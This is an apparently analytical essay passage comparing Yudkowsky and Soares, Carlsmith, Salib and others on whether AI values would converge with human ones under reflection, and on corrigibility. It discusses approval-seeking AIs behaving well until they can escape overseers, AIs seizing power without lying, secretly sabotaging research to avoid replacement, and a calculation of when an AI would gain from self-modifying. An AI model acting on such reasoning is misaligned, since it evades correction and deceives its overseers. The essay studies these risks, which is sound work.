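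Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's drives would start far from a human's, and Carlsmith agrees that AIs differ psychologically from humans much more than humans differ from each other. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, Yudkowsky says that the book doesn't rely heavily on his old fragility thesis. He thinks current technology is too crude to produce an AI whose values include love, happiness and honour and lack only music and freedom. This avoids the dilemma, but only by denying that the AI would have drives similar to Francene's.

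Yudkowsky and Soares also don't claim that humans would fully converge. They doubt that even perfect knowledge would remove every moral disagreement, though politicians with very different outlooks could agree to restrict leaded petrol once people knew it damaged children's brains. Their argument requires only modest agreement, since nearly everyone would choose not to end all life on Earth. This is a good answer for their practical purpose, but it is less fair as a comparison of endpoints because it compares people as they are now with an AI that has rebuilt itself. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that more people would turn out badly if humans could edit their own brains, much as some now spiral into drug addiction.

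A comment in the LessWrong thread *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence* argues instead that adding powerful beings with other values isn't always bad for those already here. If it were, ordinary population growth would be bad for them too, yet few people would expect to be better off on an Earth with 800 million inhabitants than on one with 8 billion. That seems right for a world in which nobody can dominate everyone else. It is less reassuring about a single mind that needs no one's cooperation to act on the values it reaches through reflection, whether that mind is an AI or a human.

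### What human training might share

An AI and a human with similar drives might end close together because language models learn from human writing. A model first learns to predict an enormous amount of it, and so acquires concepts such as honesty and harm before anyone trains it to be an assistant. Carlsmith thinks learning these concepts this early makes them more likely to shape its motives. He contrasts this with human evolution, which could not have produced motives aimed directly at genetic fitness because until recently nobody had the concept.

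In *If AIs are trained on human data…*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that such training gives human concepts a better chance of mattering to an AI, but don't think this helps much. They compare it to waiting for a million monkeys at typewriters to produce only the first act of *Hamlet*, with the typing errors corrected, instead of all of Shakespeare, which improves the odds enormously but leaves them hopeless. But a language model, unlike the monkeys, learns a great deal from human writing, so the comparison assumes that the model's drives are still close to random, which is what the two sides disagree about.

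Sharing a concept is still much less than sharing a value. Carlsmith calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, and he notes that an AI obsessed with ordinary paperclips would qualify by this standard. Francene also knows what a paperclip is, but doesn't share that AI's obsession.

Carlsmith puts more weight on how models behave. Fairly simple training has made them follow instructions and act decently in many situations that the training didn't cover. He complains that pessimists count bad surprises, such as the threatening "Sydney" persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't count the shortage of such incidents as evidence that it is easy. A commenter on his essay replies that an AI that cared only about reward would also behave well until it could escape its overseers. If 95% of helpful AIs and 90% of approval-seeking ones would pass a test,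 passing raises the odds that an AI is helpful by only about 6%. A test that approval-seekers usually failed, such as one in which the honest answer would annoy the user, would distinguish them much better.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) also addresses whether any evidence from present models could count against the book's argument. All three work at the AI company Mechanize, and they write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. A reader objects that they are wrong to insist on empirical evidence, and that Yudkowsky anticipated this demand in his early writings. An argument can deserve attention before anyone has tested it, but parts of the book's argument are testable now, including whether models with different starting values develop more similar ones when they read the same arguments. What an AI would do once it could redesign its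 own mind is much harder to test safely, and it is the part that Yudkowsky and Soares worry about most.

Human writing also contains arguments and examples of people changing their minds in response, so an AI could learn something about how humans reflect as well as what they currently think. This would make its F more similar to a human's, which might matter more than a similar V₀. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* describes philosophy as central to how people extend their concepts to new cases, such as deciding what honesty requires of a mind that can copy itself. It predicts that advanced AIs will become capable of doing this as humans do, but treats whether they will be disposed to as the greater concern. Similarly, a historian of religion can predict how a devout Calvinist would resolve a doubt without resolving their own doubts that way.

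Written rules leave some freedom too. *Constitutional AI Alignment* considers a model whose developers have given it a document setting out its values. If the document contradicts itself, a clever enough model will eventually notice and have to choose how to resolve it. The document can indicate which parts take precedence, just as a confident judgement might settle Giovanni's conflict for him. Where it doesn't, the AI has to settle the conflict some other way, and a human with the same document might settle it differently.

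The commenter who doubted Carlsmith's behavioural evidence also suspects a deeper difference in how humans and AIs reflect. The commenter suggests that humans get a small reward from thinking of themselves as kind or honest, so reflection tends to strengthen those traits. Developers mostly reward AIs for completing tasks, so an AI might treat honesty as an outside restriction on what it is trying to do and have no particular wish to keep it. This is speculative, but if it is right, an AI could say everything a thoughtful person says about honesty and still discard it on reflection.

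*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes building AIs with something like human social and moral drives. The post argues that if humans can bring about a good future, then sufficiently human-like AIs probably can as well, and if humans can't, the outlook is bad whatever anyone builds. This argument depends heavily on the AIs being sufficiently human-like, and the post says that nobody yet knows how to write the code for such drives. The reasoning is still sound as far as it goes, and it doesn't require humans to have a single endpoint. Carlsmith similarly suggests that if humans would converge on reflection, it is important to find out what would lead an AI to converge with them. He isn't sure that the characters current AIs present are far outside the human range.

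### How much the distance matters

An AI whose values end up far from humanity's could still create something worth having. In a 2018 post, *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, Christiano distinguished whether an AI is trying to do what people want from whether it would be a good successor to them. He noted that many people feel they should be happy for their AI descendants whatever they choose, and suggested that this comes from picturing AIs as children. Picturing them as corporations would be just as reasonable, and fewer people would be happy to leave the universe to a corporation. But he thought some unaligned AIs might be good successors, for instance if they came from a simulated civilization with a history rather like humanity's.

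*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* objects to the opposite stereotype, that an AI nobody has carefully aligned will be a paperclip maximizer or have random preferences. Citing a Twitter poll, the author suspects that this stereotype is much of the reason people believe such an AI's future would have almost no value for a utilitarian. A utilitarian who cares about happiness wherever it occurs can accept much larger differences in the AI's other tastes than someone who cares about human traditions in particular. So Francene can't judge how bad a given distance would be without consulting her own values, including whether she wants other minds to get what they want.

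The same goes for the AI. Carlsmith mentions "nice" value systems, which care at least a little about how things go by others' standards, as a clear exception to fragility. When resources are vast, a little might be enough, as it was for the people who would have been content with one galaxy in 20 billion. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that humans can care slightly about nearly anything they hear of, but argue that an AI would have to care about people in precisely the right way, which is a narrow target. A person can love tigers, for example, and still keep a few in a well-run zoo.

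Carlsmith is less worried mainly because he doesn't want AIs to act on the endpoints of their reflection at all. He distinguishes a sovereign AI, whose values are so good that people could let it run the future without being able to correct it, from a corrigible one, which has imperfect values but follows instructions and accepts correction. A sovereign AI's values would have to be almost exactly right, whereas a corrigible AI mainly has to rule out certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, and slightly odd concepts may be good enough for that.

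He illustrates this with "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. People's concepts of honesty differ too, and someone can be perfectly trustworthy even if they would disagree with another person about some bizarre hypothetical. Suppose honesty and schmonesty disagree about one situation in a thousand. An AI that encounters a hundred random situations has a 90% chance of never meeting one where they disagree. But if it searches a million possible plans for one that is profitable and technically schmonest, the concepts will disagree about roughly a thousand of those plans, and some of these may be very profitable.

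Carlsmith recognizes this danger. An AI that won't lie might find a way to seize power without lying, and an AI that gives a rule too little weight will break it when enough is at stake. He also wants developers to limit what AIs are able to do, and he hopes to rely on AIs of intermediate ability before anyone has to trust a superintelligent one. He is right that nobody has shown corrigibility to be as fragile as values are supposed to be, but its sturdiness hasn't been shown either.

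If an AI can revise its motives, it may on reflection come to see schmonesty as an obstacle and remove it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that an AI could undo its engineers' progress in an afternoon if it decided it would rather have other goals. Carlsmith's corrigible AI is therefore safe only while it wants to remain corrigible or lacks the means to change.

### Whether an AI would refuse to change

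An AI that knew all this might not want to change. Salib argues that people's reasons to fear a more capable AI are also reasons for an AI to fear an improved version of itself. He adds that talk of an AI's fears can be a metaphor for how it would act. Suppose an AI trained to make paperclips has come to care about bending metal into paperclip shapes. It trains a better version, which discovers that casting is more efficient and comes to care about casting. This is progress by the standard of the original training, but the first AI would regard it as a disaster.

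Training the new AI on the same target doesn't solve the problem, because training on that target produced the love of bending in the first place. The first AI could try to copy its actual goals instead, but those are spread across billions of numbers that neither it nor anyone else can interpret. Exact copies would share its goals, but they would be rivals if each wanted to bend the metal itself. The forum post *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement* makes the same basic argument.

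Salib's prediction depends on the order in which an AI acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognizing the risk, and making sure that an improved version keeps its goals. In three of the six possible orders, the AI improves itself without stopping, and in the other three it pauses until it can preserve its goals. Salib thinks that recognizing the risk is the easiest, since ordinary cinema audiences can follow *Terminator 2*, while few people can advance the state of AI and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore expects progress to level off at about human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it.

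Developers already use their models to help build the next ones, whether or not the models want this, so AIs may not have much say. Salib considers whether AIs might secretly sabotage such research, partly because developers tend to stop running a model once they have a better one. But an AI that expects to be shut down also has less to lose by changing.

Suppose an AI expects to achieve a fraction v of what it wants if it stays as it is. By improving itself, it expects to achieve 0.9 if its goals survive and nothing if they don't. It should improve itself if the chance that its goals survive is more than v/0.9. A secure AI with v at 0.8 would need to be at least 89% sure. One that expects its developers to replace it, with v at 0.1, would need to be only 11% sure. So whether fear of value change outweighs the benefits of greater ability depends on the AI's situation. Greater intelligence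 helps with whatever goals the improved AI ends up with, which may not be its current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore go too far when they say that AIs able to improve themselves probably will because intelligence helps with any goal.

Some improvements also seem fairly safe, such as faster hardware or better tools, which an AI could use without retraining itself. Salib replies that a large increase in speed alone might change a mind's priorities, as it probably would for a human who thought so fast that the physical world seemed frozen. Others expect AIs to proceed in small steps. According to *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, the first AIs able to do this work might align a slightly more capable successor using the same methods humans had used on them. But small errors could accumulate, as in Christiano's chain of delegates.

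An AI could also change itself gradually and go back if it disliked the result. In an online reply to his critics, Salib points out that the changed AI would have to make that decision, and it would want to keep its new goals. The altruist who considers reading the egoist novel has the same problem, since afterwards she will be glad she read it. She could ask a friend to intervene, and an AI could leave an unchanged copy in charge, provided the copy could overrule a more capable successor.

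However, Salib's argument is about becoming more capable, not about reflecting. An AI can decline to retrain itself, but it can't easily avoid noticing that two of its drives conflict when a task requires it to choose between them. Salib's paperclip AI knows that it wants to bend metal, but an AI with the tangle of drives that Yudkowsky and Soares describe might not know what it wants, and would have to reflect to find out what it was trying to protect. If, like Giovanni, it had several equally good ways to resolve a conflict, it would not yet have a complete set of values to preserve.

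An AI that stopped reflecting early would not move closer to people either, because it would stay as far from Francene as its starting drives had put it. Stopping would be an advantage if reflection would have widened that gap, and a loss if better arguments would have narrowed it. An AI that wanted approval more than it wanted to be helpful would protect that desire as carefully as any other.
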